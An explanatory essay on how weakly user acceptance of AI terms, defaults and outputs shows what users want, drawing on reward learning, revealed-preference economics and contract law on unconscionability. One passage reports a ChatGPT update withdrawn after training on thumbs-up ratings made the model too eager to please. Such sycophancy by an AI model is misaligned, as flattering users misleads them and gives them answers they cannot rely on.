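# When user acceptance is weak evidence of what users want from AI

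## What does it mean to accept something from an AI product?

People accept things from AI products when they click "I agree" on terms of service, leave new features switched on, or press a thumbs-up under an answer. Companies record these acts and often treat them as evidence of what users want. Sometimes the evidence is good, but it is weaker when users did not know what they were agreeing to or could refuse only by giving up something they needed.

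Suppose a company announces new terms that let it train future models on users' conversations with its AI assistant. Users who don't agree within a month lose access. Nearly all of them agree, and the company reports that its users support the change. Some may well support it, but the company's count doesn't distinguish them from any who disliked the terms, or never read them, and agreed because they need the assistant for work.

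Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, did something close to this in August 2025, except that users could refuse to let the company train models on their chats and still keep the assistant. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users of its consumer plans until October 8 to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to do both to keep using Claude. If they refused training, Anthropic kept their data for 30 days instead of five years. The number of users who allowed training would therefore be better evidence of opinion on training than the number who accepted the terms, though it would still depend on how the pop-up presented the choice.

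### Three kinds of acceptance

Users of AI products accept terms, features and outputs, and they do so in different ways.

People usually accept terms by clicking before they use a product, but they can also accept them without clicking. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the chatbot Grok, become an agreement when a person accepts them or just uses the service. Someone who types a question can therefore be agreeing to waive class actions, as far as local law allows.

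Users mostly accept features by continuing to use the product. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the personal and family versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the price. In Australia, the annual personal plan went from A$109 to A$159, according to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* (2025) by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the regulator suing Microsoft over the change. Microsoft made the same change in Britain. *Microsoft Copilot and subscription transparency* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, explains that customers there moved automatically to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they chose an alternative or cancelled, so a subscriber could accept Copilot by doing nothing.

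Users accept outputs and actions many times a day while using a product. A programmer presses Tab to take a line of code that the editor suggests. A user picks "Allow once" or "Always allow" when an assistant needs permission to act on their behalf. Keeping an output can also count as acceptance. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measures how often its AI agent's edits stay in the user's code.

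A single act of this last kind is probably the most informative, because the user can see the output itself. But the user may still not be able to judge it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, advises developers to trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

### The basic terms

The following terms recur in arguments about acceptance, and all of them have counterparts outside computing.

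| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Any act by which a user goes along with an offer | A dinner guest eats what the host serves |
| Endorsement | Wanting the accepted thing itself, when one understands it and could have refused it at little cost | A regular who knows the whole menu orders the fish again |
| Preference signal | An observed act that a developer treats as information about what users want | A baker notes which cakes sell out by noon |
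| Take-it-or-leave-it offer | An offer whose terms the user cannot change, so that the only choices are to accept all of it or go without | A driver at a car park barrier pays the posted rate or drives on |
| Outside option | What the user has left after refusing | For that driver, a free space ten minutes' walk away |
| Bundle | Several things that a person can accept or refuse only together | A hotel sells the room and breakfast at a single price |
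| Default | What happens if the user does nothing | A magazine subscription renews each year |
| Clickwrap | Online terms that the user accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box | A traveller ticks the box above "Pay" on a rail ticket site |
| Contract of adhesion | A standard contract that one side writes and offers to the other without negotiation | A customer signs the printed form at a car-hire desk |

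A developer can observe whether a user accepts something, but has to infer whether the user endorses it, meaning that they want it. This is harder when a product bundles several things into one choice, as Google's assistant Gemini does with a setting called "Keep activity". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that while the setting is on, Google saves the user's chats and uses them to improve its services, which includes training AI models and having human reviewers read some of the chats. When the user turns it off, Google stops training on future chats, except where the user sends feedback, and keeps them for only 72 hours. The user also loses some connected apps, including Google Workspace. A user who wants to keep their chat history therefore has to accept model training too. Audio recordings have a separate setting, and Google does not use them to improve its services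 unless the user turns it on.

Graham Barlow, an editor at the technology site TechRadar, wrote about encountering the bundle in *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* (2026). After a warning about human review, Barlow went to turn the setting off, learned that older conversations would disappear, and left it on. Barlow clearly objects to the review, but the setting is on, just as it is for a user who is happy to help train Gemini. Barlow points out that ChatGPT has a training switch that doesn't affect saved conversations.

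### How feedback becomes training

A company that misreads its users' acceptance of terms may publish a misleading statement. If it misreads their acceptance of outputs, the mistake can end up in the product, because developers use people's reactions to train AI systems. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. First, the developer starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Second, the developer records people's reactions to its answers, typically by asking someone which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those reactions and give any answer a score. Third, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the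 language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

No person needs to look at the answers in that last step because the reward model scores them, based only on its training on people's recorded reactions. Even a careful reaction has a limited meaning. As Lambert notes, the answer a rater chooses is often just better than the others on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

Many of the reactions come from paid raters, but some come from ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Users who tried the update in advance had seemed to like it. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback is critical to its decisions, and that "it's ultimately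 our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

Acceptance can also serve directly as the reward in training. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains its code-suggestion model. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show a suggestion only if it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%. The model Cursor trained along these lines made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate.

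Cursor applies a related method to Composer, its coding agent, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". The arithmetic in the Tab example cannot show that the reward meets this condition, because *p* is the probability of a keystroke.

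*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the user's true preference, *Y*\*, which nobody observes, from the feedback the developer does observe, *Y*, such as copying or sharing an answer. A third variable, *T*, records whether the user gives feedback at all. The paper treats a copy as the joint outcome of the preference and the action, so a user who did not copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no reason to copy it. Users can also act without the preference, as when they give a thumbs-up out of politeness or click "I agree" because they need to keep an account. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in public use, describes models trained to predict whether users would react with an emoji or ask for a new answer, and calls the effective use of such signals in training an open research question.

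### Revealed preference and reflective endorsement

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which applies the concept to AI models themselves, defines a revealed preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. It contrasts this with a stated preference, which a person reports without having to face the consequences.

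There are good reasons to judge what people want by what they do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites evidence that people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences and that their answers to hypothetical questions can be especially inaccurate. Choices can also reveal preferences that people struggle to put into words. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the instructions that person had written for an AI. Politeness also affects choices less than it affects stated opinions. A customer may praise a recommendation to be polite, but is unlikely to buy the product for that reason. Finally, a developer who defers to users' choices leaves the judgment with them, which many people would consider respectful.

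The rival view holds that what matters is what a person would endorse on reflection. Suppose someone lets an assistant write every difficult email for a year, then regrets losing the skill. Each acceptance was a real choice, but on the reflective view the later regret still counts against the arrangement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defends a version of this view. It argues that preferences change over time, so a system that relies only on the preferences people express while using it favours their earlier or momentary states. It defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when looking back on it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) adds that in unfamiliar situations people seldom have fully formed preferences to extract, and form them by thinking the matter through.

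Both views are hard to apply. To infer preferences from choices, an observer has to know what the alternatives were, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an AI may credit a user with rejecting options that the user never looked at. The reflective view has to say which later moment counts. *Constructive Alignment* fixes a single point in time for simplicity and acknowledges that a longer window is possible. The reflective view also has to find out what the person would think. Clatterbuck and colleagues call these preferences "deep", consider them the hardest to elicit, and suggest that a developer who wanted to follow them against a user's words and actions would need constraints learned from somewhere other than the user. A critic can reasonably worry that those constraints would reflect the developer's own opinions.

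Endorsement, as the table uses the term, requires that users understood what they accepted and could easily have refused it, but not that they reflected on it at length. An economist who trusts choices can also regard understanding and ease of refusal as relevant to what a choice reveals.

### Whether a yes binds, permits or informs

People often confuse three questions about acceptance: whether it binds the user, whether it makes the company's conduct permissible, and whether it is evidence of what the user wants. The Microsoft case helps distinguish them.

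Accepting a contract generally binds a person to its terms, whether or not they read them. When subscriptions renewed at the higher price, for instance, customers paid it. However, a court can refuse to enforce terms that are unconscionable, meaning unfairly obtained and unfairly one-sided.

Permissibility concerns the company's conduct. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million Australian customers by telling them to accept Copilot at the new price or cancel, when a "Classic" plan without Copilot was available at the old price. The regulator says subscribers could find that plan only by starting to cancel. Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* (2026) reports that Microsoft's public announcement of January 2025 did say existing customers could switch to a plan without Copilot. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened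 its own investigation in July 2026 and had made no finding at that stage, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). If a court or regulator rules against Microsoft, customers' renewals will not have made its conduct lawful.

A company's conduct can also be permissible on grounds other than the user's agreement. For users covered by EU and UK data protection law, Google's notice gives "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using chats to improve its models. Google relies on consent for fewer things, such as using audio recordings. It therefore does not need to argue that a European who chats with Gemini has consented to this use of their chats.

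Whether acceptance is evidence of what users want depends on facts about the people who accepted. The ACCC believes that many subscribers would have taken the Classic plan had they known about it. Microsoft could win in court even if that belief is right, and could lose even if some subscribers liked Copilot. Similarly, the company with the new terms may have a contract that binds every user who clicked, and may be using their conversations lawfully, even if its statement that users support the change is false.

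## What can be inferred from a yes when the only alternative is to go without?

In the opening example, users who agreed to the new terms preferred the AI assistant with training to no assistant. What we can infer from this about their view of the training depends on how much they value the assistant and what they could use instead.

### The highest cost a user will accept

Suppose users can put a monthly dollar value on everything involved. Let *g* be what the assistant is worth to a user after they have paid for it, and let *c* be what the training term costs them in lost privacy or worry. Let *o* be the value of their outside option, such as a weaker assistant from another company. For a user who likes the term, *c* is negative. The user accepts when

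*g* − *c* ≥ *o*, or equivalently *c* ≤ *g* − *o*.

Acceptance therefore shows only that the user would pay no more than *g* − *o* to avoid the term. If *g* is $30 a month and *o* is $5, the user will accept any term they would pay up to $25 a month to avoid. A user who is glad to help train the model and one who would pay $24 a month to avoid doing so will both accept.

The limit of 25 depends on the product and its alternatives, so it can change while users' opinions of the term stay the same. Suppose *g* and *o* are 30 and 5 for everyone, and users' dislike of the term ranges evenly from 0 to 50. Half of them accept. If the company then releases a better model that raises *g* to 40, the limit rises to 35 and 70% accept the same term. A chart of acceptance over time would suggest that users had come to dislike the term less, although nobody's opinion of it had changed. Acceptance would also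 rise if the rival assistant closed down and *o* fell.

All this assumes that users know about the term. Someone who hasn't read it decides based on the burden they imagine, which may be zero, so their acceptance doesn't set even an upper limit on the real burden.

### How much a yes changes the odds

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is the probability that a user who endorses the term accepts the offer, divided by the probability that a user who doesn't endorse it accepts. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds that a user endorses the term by this ratio gives the odds after the user accepts.

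Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users endorse the training term. All 200 accept, and 790 of the other 800 also accept because they want the assistant. The likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 98.75%, or about 1.01. Endorsers make up 20% of all users and 20.2% of those who accept.

Now suppose the company makes training a separate switch that users can turn off without losing anything. Of the endorsers, 190 leave it on, and 10 turn it off by mistake or for unrelated reasons. Of the others, 80 leave it on. The ratio is now 95% divided by 10%, or 9.5.

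| | Take-it-or-leave-it offer | Free switch |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsers who accept | 200 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Other users who accept | 790 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Overall acceptance | 99% | 27% |
| Likelihood ratio of acceptance | 1.01 | 9.5 |
| Endorsers among those who accept | 20.2% | 70.4% |
| Endorsers among those who refuse | 0% | 1.4% |

An individual user's yes is much better evidence in the column with 27% than in the column with 99%, although the company would probably rather announce the 99%. A larger sample doesn't help, because the ratio would still be 1.01 with a million users in the same proportions.

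Asking the same people again doesn't help much either. If each yes were independent evidence, a user would have to accept the bundle about 179 times to provide as much evidence as leaving the free switch on once. But a user who accepts in January because they need the assistant will probably accept in February for the same reason, so later acceptances add almost nothing.

The free switch is good evidence only because most people who dislike the term turn it off. If 400 of the 800 left it on because they hadn't noticed it, the ratio would fall to 1.9, and endorsers would make up 32% of those who left it on.

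### Why a refusal tells more

A user who refuses the bundle shows that *c* is greater than *g* − *o*. With the values above, the term must cost them more than $25 a month, which is a strong objection. A user who accepts may like the term, or may dislike it by any amount up to and including $25 a month. As people need a product more, their acceptance shows less about its terms and a refusal shows more. Ten refusals among 1,000 users who depend on an assistant may therefore deserve more attention than the 990 acceptances.

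This holds only if the person who refused wanted the product. Someone who values the assistant at 6 and the outside option at 5 will refuse if a term lowers the assistant's value to them by 2, and someone who has stopped using the assistant may refuse without considering the term at all. Refusals by regular users are better evidence, since their past use suggests that *g* was well above *o*.

With a free switch, the two choices are closer to equally informative. Leaving it on suggests that *c* is zero or less, and turning it off suggests that *c* is above zero, but neither shows how far *c* is from zero.

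### How an observer could find the cost

To learn *c* itself, an observer needs to see what users do when the offer changes. A company could vary the price, the terms or the alternatives.

The company can vary the price by selling the assistant with training at the usual rate and without training for *d* dollars more. Both versions include the assistant, so *g* and *o* cancel out for anyone who wants one of them. That user picks the version with training when *c* is at most *d*. If the company sets *d* at 2 for some randomly chosen users and at 5 or 10 for others, the share who choose training at each price shows how *c* varies among them. Websites that ask readers to accept tracking or pay a fee offer a similar choice. However, the method measures what people will pay, so it understates the objections of people with little money.

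The company could instead remove the term for a random half of its users and compare acceptance rates between the halves. The difference shows how many people refuse because of the term. In the example of 1,000 users, it would be at most one percentage point, and the company would learn nothing about the users who dislike the term but stay.

Varying the alternatives can show how much the training term lowers an assistant's value to a single user. Suppose that without the term, someone would leave the assistant only for a rival worth at least 30 to them, but with the term, they would leave for a rival worth at least 21. The term lowers the assistant's value to that person by 9.

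Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, cites an earlier result that enough variation in product characteristics makes it possible to identify how tastes are distributed among consumers. Suleymanov's own model concerns an AI agent that sometimes follows its user's preferences and sometimes its own. An analyst cannot recover both sets of preferences by seeing the agent choose from a single menu, but generally can by seeing it choose from many different menus, with at least four alternatives in all. Even then, the analyst cannot tell which set belongs to the user.

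Statistical corrections can make up for some missing comparisons. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, estimated the tastes of an online wine retailer's customers. Purchase records favour wines that customers often see, and the paper warns against "conflating exposure with taste". Its method estimates how likely each comparison was to be observed and gives the unlikely ones more weight, so that a comparison with a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts ten times. The method predicted purchases better than a benchmark based on popularity, especially for wines that a customer hadn't bought before. But it cannot correct for a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because users had no chance to choose between the assistant with the term and the assistant without it, so there are no observations to weight. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar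 practical conclusion about AI training data, recommending that developers move from passive collection to targeted interventions.

### How AI systems learn from choices

Researchers who train AI systems on human behaviour face the same problem and have a standard way to represent it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each human act as a choice from a set of options. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a rater picks the better of two answers, but often they are implicit. When someone switches a robot off, the other option was to let it carry on, so the choice indicates that the person preferred it to stop. The paper interprets a reward given to a robot, the counterpart of a thumbs-up, as a sign that the robot's behaviour was at least as good as the person expected.

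The model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most. The probability that a person chooses option *a* from a set of options *S* is

P(*a*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every option *b* in *S*. Here *r* is the reward, meaning how much the person values an option's result, and *β* measures how reliably they pick the best one. The learning system observes the choice and works backwards to the rewards that would make it probable. As *β* grows very large, the formula turns into a simple constraint: the chosen option must be at least as good as every other option in *S*. For the bundle, the constraint is the inequality *g* − *c* ≥ *o*.

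Because the sum covers all the options, the same act can be strong or weak evidence depending on what else the person could have done. Suppose one user values the training term at $5 a month and another would pay $10 a month to avoid it, with *g* at 30, *o* at 5 and *β* at 0.2. If they must accept the term or leave, the formula gives acceptance probabilities of 99.8% and 95.3%, a likelihood ratio of 1.05. If they can also switch the term off for free, the probabilities that they leave it on are 73% and 12%, a ratio of about 6. A system that saw a user accept the bundle but wrongly assumed a free switch was available would use a ratio of about 6 instead of 1.05.

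Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system may get the implicit set of options wrong and then infer the wrong reward. Leaving the set implicit is still useful because nobody has to list everything a person could have done.

### What happens when the assumed options are wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot infers a person's preferences from a choice but is wrong about which options they considered. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

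The researchers tested the idea in simulations. A person chose the best available route across a grid containing lava, and a robot tried to infer from the route what the person valued. The robot's list of possible routes was wrong in one of five ways. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot given the correct list.

Median regret was zero in all five conditions, so the mistake often did no harm, but mean regret varied widely. It was highest, at 2.059, when the best route was unavailable to the person and the robot's list included routes the person didn't have while omitting some they did. It was −0.001 when the person did have the best route, and 0.228 when the robot's list included all of the person's real routes as well as the extra ones. A few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7, pulled up the mean in the worst condition. In such cases the robot could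 infer the opposite of the truth. If the person had only bad routes and took the least bad, but the robot's list contained mostly better ones, the robot concluded that the person liked lava.

In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This small error produced a regret of 0.666. Microsoft's subscribers would be in a similar position to the simulated person if, as the ACCC alleges, many renewed without knowing about the Classic plan.

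Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. In their simulations, when the robot assumed the person had more options than they did, this did no harm on average as long as the best option was one the person really had. They also proved that such errors cancel out in expectation if the person would make the same choice from either list of options and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not. A take-it-or-leave-it offer doesn't meet the condition about the best option when the user dislikes the term, because the best option is then the product without it, which the company never offered. This matches the simulated case in which the extra options did harm on average, with a mean regret of 0.228.

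The experiments used small artificial worlds and mostly random lists of options, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the error in a real product. The experiments do show how the error arises, and later work has examined other wrong assumptions about people. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that even small errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, which gives developers a reason to keep improving their models. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, developers will never realistically eliminate ambiguity and wrong assumptions from this kind of inference,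 except possibly in very narrow domains.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, they do about as well as the best fixed strategy. In general, the paper finds, an observer can learn which action that person prefers in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person with a cognitive bias who learns by choosing repeatedly among options that sometimes pay off. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the person mistakes half its failures for successes. To them it seems to succeed 70% of the time, so they behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option really does. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two they are watching, however long they watch.

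The proposed remedy is for the observer to intervene by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a person with strong confirmation bias, who discounts failures that contradict their beliefs, keeps choosing it. The test works for confirmation bias when the person is already confident enough in the option, but it can fail for a fixed bias like the one in the example. It also requires the observer to make things go wrong for the user. Changing a price or adding a free switch is a gentler way to intervene.

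### What economists say about choice and welfare

The inequality assumes that people know *g*, *c* and *o* and act accordingly. Many economists doubt that people reliably do, and have warned against inferring a person's interests directly from their choices.

Part of the disagreement is over what a preference is. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ranking as a formal description of them, whatever their motives. The economist Amartya Sen, a prominent critic of the theory, distinguished two interpretations of a preference ranking, which Hausman (2012) discusses. It can represent how much a person expects to benefit from each option, or what they choose. These can differ, as when a user lets a company train on their medical questions in the hope of helping other patients, while expecting to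 gain nothing and lose some privacy. Their choice shows that they are willing, but the company would be wrong to cite it as proof that the training term benefits its users.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances in which people's choices are especially likely to depart from their real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by third parties, and benefits and drawbacks that arrive at different times. An AI subscription can easily involve several of these. It may renew automatically, its terms may be long to read, the customer may have used the product for only a few weeks, and its effects on their skills may not appear for years.

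Pension plans provide evidence on passive choice. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had enrolled after six months when they had to sign up themselves. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The wish to save for retirement is unlikely to have changed that much. Where an employer required new staff to state a choice by a deadline, the enrolment rate was between the two, slightly closer to the automatic rate.

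Beshears and colleagues recommend such active decisions as one way to learn what people want. They also suggest giving some weight to what people say about their own choices, and more weight to the choices of experienced and well-informed people. For example, new credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the early fees are largely mistakes rather than a price customers willingly pay. By the same reasoning, an AI company should give more weight to a setting that customers keep after a year of use than to one they accepted on the first day.

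Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is better for people from their choices, even when those choices are inconsistent. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If someone keeps an AI feature when it is on by default but does without it when it is off by default, their choices conflict, and the method leaves the two options unranked. The method also requires knowing what the person would choose from every finite set of options, but a take-it-or-leave-it offer reveals their choice from only one. Bernheim and Rangel also propose disregarding choices people made while mistaken about what was available. If Microsoft's subscribers mistakenly believed that they had to accept Copilot or cancel, this rule would exclude their renewals.

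None of these economists concludes that choices should be ignored. Beshears and colleagues say they would take consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if forced to choose. Bernheim and Rangel adopt the view that choices are a good guide "because they are choices", not because they reflect something else. Even a critic can accept that a person who understood an offer and took it has shown that they preferred it to the other options they faced.

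Some decisions depend on whether users prefer the product to going without. If a regulator were considering whether to ban the assistant in the example, 990 informed acceptances out of 1,000 would be strong evidence that most users would rather have it, even with the training term. If the company were considering whether to drop the term and keep the assistant, it would need to know how users rank the versions with and without the term. The acceptances don't show this, because the company has offered users only the version with the term.

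## When does the law refuse to treat a signature as agreement?

Contract law usually holds people to what they sign, whether or not they wanted it. Courts make an exception for unconscionable contracts, and to apply it they have had to decide how much a signature shows about the signer. The best-known American case began with a stereo bought on credit.

### The stereo and the furniture

Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods in instalments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington, D.C. She was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government. Each purchase came with a printed form that described the sale as a lease. The store owned each item until Williams had paid its full price and could take it back if she missed a payment.

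The form also said how the store would divide her payments, in a clause that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit called "rather obscure" in *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). The store split each payment across every item she still owed money on, in proportion to what she owed on each, so no balance reached zero until they all did. If she fell behind on her newest purchase, the store could repossess things she had bought years before.

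By April 1962, Williams owed $164. She then bought a $514.95 stereo, raising her debt to about $678. If she had then paid $20 a month, less than $5 of each payment would have counted towards the older goods. After nine payments she would still have owed about $120 on them, though the same $180 would have cleared them if it had gone to the oldest debts first. But she defaulted soon after buying the stereo, and the store, which she had paid $1,400 over the years, sued to recover everything she had bought since December 1957.

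The trial court ruled for the store. A local appeals court condemned the sale but upheld the ruling because it thought it had no legal power to help Williams. It noted that the store knew her circumstances, since the back of the stereo contract listed her income and the name of her social worker. The D.C. Circuit held that courts did have the power to refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. It described unconscionability as an "absence of meaningful choice" for one party together with terms unreasonably favourable to the other. To decide whether a buyer had a meaningful choice, a court should consider all the circumstances, including each side's bargaining power, the buyer's education and whether the seller hid important terms in fine print. It should judge the terms against the business practices of the time and place.

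Part of the court's reasoning is about evidence of consent. People who sign without knowing the terms ordinarily take the risk of a one-sided bargain. But the court thought it "hardly likely" that someone with little bargaining power who signs a commercially unreasonable contract, knowing little or nothing of its terms, ever consented to all of them.

The D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether Williams's contract was unconscionable, because the lower courts had made no findings on that point. What Williams had understood therefore remained in dispute, and her signature does not settle it. Judge Danaher, dissenting, thought she had "known precisely where she stood". According to Quimbee's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co*, a summary for law students, she believed that she could pay off each item as she bought it.

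### A rule without a definition

While the case was in progress, Congress adopted the Uniform Commercial Code for the District of Columbia. The code is a model statute on commercial law that American states can enact. The adoption came too late to govern Williams's contracts, but the court treated section 2-302 as a persuasive statement of the law.

Under that section, a judge who finds that a contract or clause was "unconscionable at the time it was made" may refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit how the clause applies. Before the judge decides, both sides can present evidence about the contract's commercial setting, purpose and effect. The section doesn't define "unconscionable". According to its official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) publishes with the statute, the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to undo an allocation of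 risks because one side had superior bargaining power. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is therefore not unconscionable simply because the customer couldn't negotiate.

Leff (1967), in *Unconscionability and the Code*, complained that readers could learn nothing from the Code's section on unconscionability about what "unconscionable" meant, except that it was an insult. Leff argued that how the parties came to agree and what they agreed to are separate legal concerns. A court may cancel a contract that someone signed at gunpoint, however fair its terms. It may also refuse to enforce a freely negotiated sale of a horse if owning horses is illegal. Leff called unfairness in the bargaining "procedural unconscionability" and unfairness in the resulting contract "substantive unconscionability", and blamed the drafters for not distinguishing them. Courts have used the two terms ever since.

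Earlier drafts of the section dealt more directly with what acceptance shows. Under the 1941 draft, if a block of standard terms was unfair and the trade did not require it, a company relying on one of those terms had to show, beyond the signature, that the other party knew what the term said and intended it to apply. The drafting committee withdrew this version as too unpredictable. Under the 1943 draft, signers could escape a form's clauses only if the contract as a whole was unconscionable and they had not read the clauses.

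Leff noticed that the 1941 draft did not settle the case of a customer who knows exactly what a harsh clause says but has no power to change it. The customer isn't surprised, which might seem to protect the contract from challenge, but nobody has bargained over the clause. Many users of AI products who read the terms are in this position. Their acceptance is informed, but it doesn't show that they wanted the clause.

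### More of one, less of the other

Courts now commonly look for both kinds of unfairness, and some let a large amount of one make up for a small amount of the other. The California Supreme Court set out this "sliding scale" in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). Two former employees wanted to sue over losing their jobs, but their employer had required them to agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The requirement covered employees' wrongful termination claims but not the employer's claims against them.

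The court first found that the agreement was a contract of adhesion, because the employer imposed it as a condition of employment and gave no opportunity to negotiate. The court observed that few people are in a position to turn down a job over an arbitration clause. It cited an earlier case in which even a company's chief financial officer had signed a contract of adhesion, because the officer could not negotiate either.

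Adhesion alone did not make the agreement unenforceable. The court required both procedural and substantive unconscionability, but not in equal amounts. The more oppressive a term is, the less evidence of a defective process a court needs before refusing to enforce it, and vice versa. The employees won, and California courts have since applied the decision well beyond employment. The law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes them as extending it to any "power imbalance analogous to that of an employer-employee relationship".

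A Canadian case about an app shows how the scale would work, although California's rule doesn't bind Canadian courts. David Heller delivered food in Ontario for UberEats. To become a driver, he had to click to accept a long standard contract, which he could reject but not change. It required him to arbitrate any legal dispute with Uber in the Netherlands, under the International Chamber of Commerce. The contract did not mention the cost, and Heller later learned that he would have to pay almost US$15,000 just to begin, before legal fees or travel. He earned between C$400 and C$600 a week before tax and expenses, or roughly C$21,000 to C$31,000 a year. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020), starting an arbitration would have taken most of his yearly income.

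The term was substantively extreme because a driver with a valid claim could not realistically pursue it. The procedural facts were more ordinary. Millions of people click through long contracts they can't negotiate, and nobody threatened Heller or lied to him, though the contract left out the fee. On California's scale, that modest procedural defect would be enough because the term was so harsh. If the contract had instead required arbitration in Toronto for a stated fee of C$50, the same click would probably have bound him.

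The majority of the Canadian court found the clause unconscionable and let Heller's lawsuit continue. It added that a court can set an agreement aside even if the stronger party did not mean to take advantage of the weaker one. Justice Brown agreed with the result but reasoned instead that the clause denied Heller access to justice and undermined the rule of law. Justice Côté dissented and would have respected the agreement to arbitrate.

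### What does an unread form say about the person who signed it?

The doctrine of unconscionability removes the worst terms but doesn't explain why the rest should bind a person who never read them. Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the code's article on sales, began his influential answer by conceding that, as far as specific standard terms are concerned, "there is no assent at all". *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) quotes the passage and explains how it still shapes American law.

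According to Llewellyn, customers specifically agree to the few terms they negotiated, such as the price, and to the general type of transaction. They also give "blanket assent" to the other terms on the seller's form, as long as those terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undermine what they negotiated. Llewellyn assumed that businesses compete to offer reasonable deals and know better than judges which terms suit a trade. On this account, customers leave the details to the seller, much as diners leave the seasoning to the cook, who cannot tell from an order how much salt the diner likes.

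Blanket assent therefore gives a company a reason to enforce its terms but no evidence that customers like them. Whether people have such a general willingness in mind when they sign is an empirical question. Meiklejohn (1994), in *Castles in the Air*, found the idea intuitively appealing for large organisations that trade on standard forms, but wrote that it "lacks empirical support" even for them.

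The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the institute's restatements but are not bound by them. Under section 211, people who sign a form usually adopt its terms, but subsection (3) excludes a term from the agreement if the business had reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed had they known the form contained it. According to a comment on the section, a business should realise this when, for example, a term is "bizarre or oppressive" or defeats the purpose of the deal.

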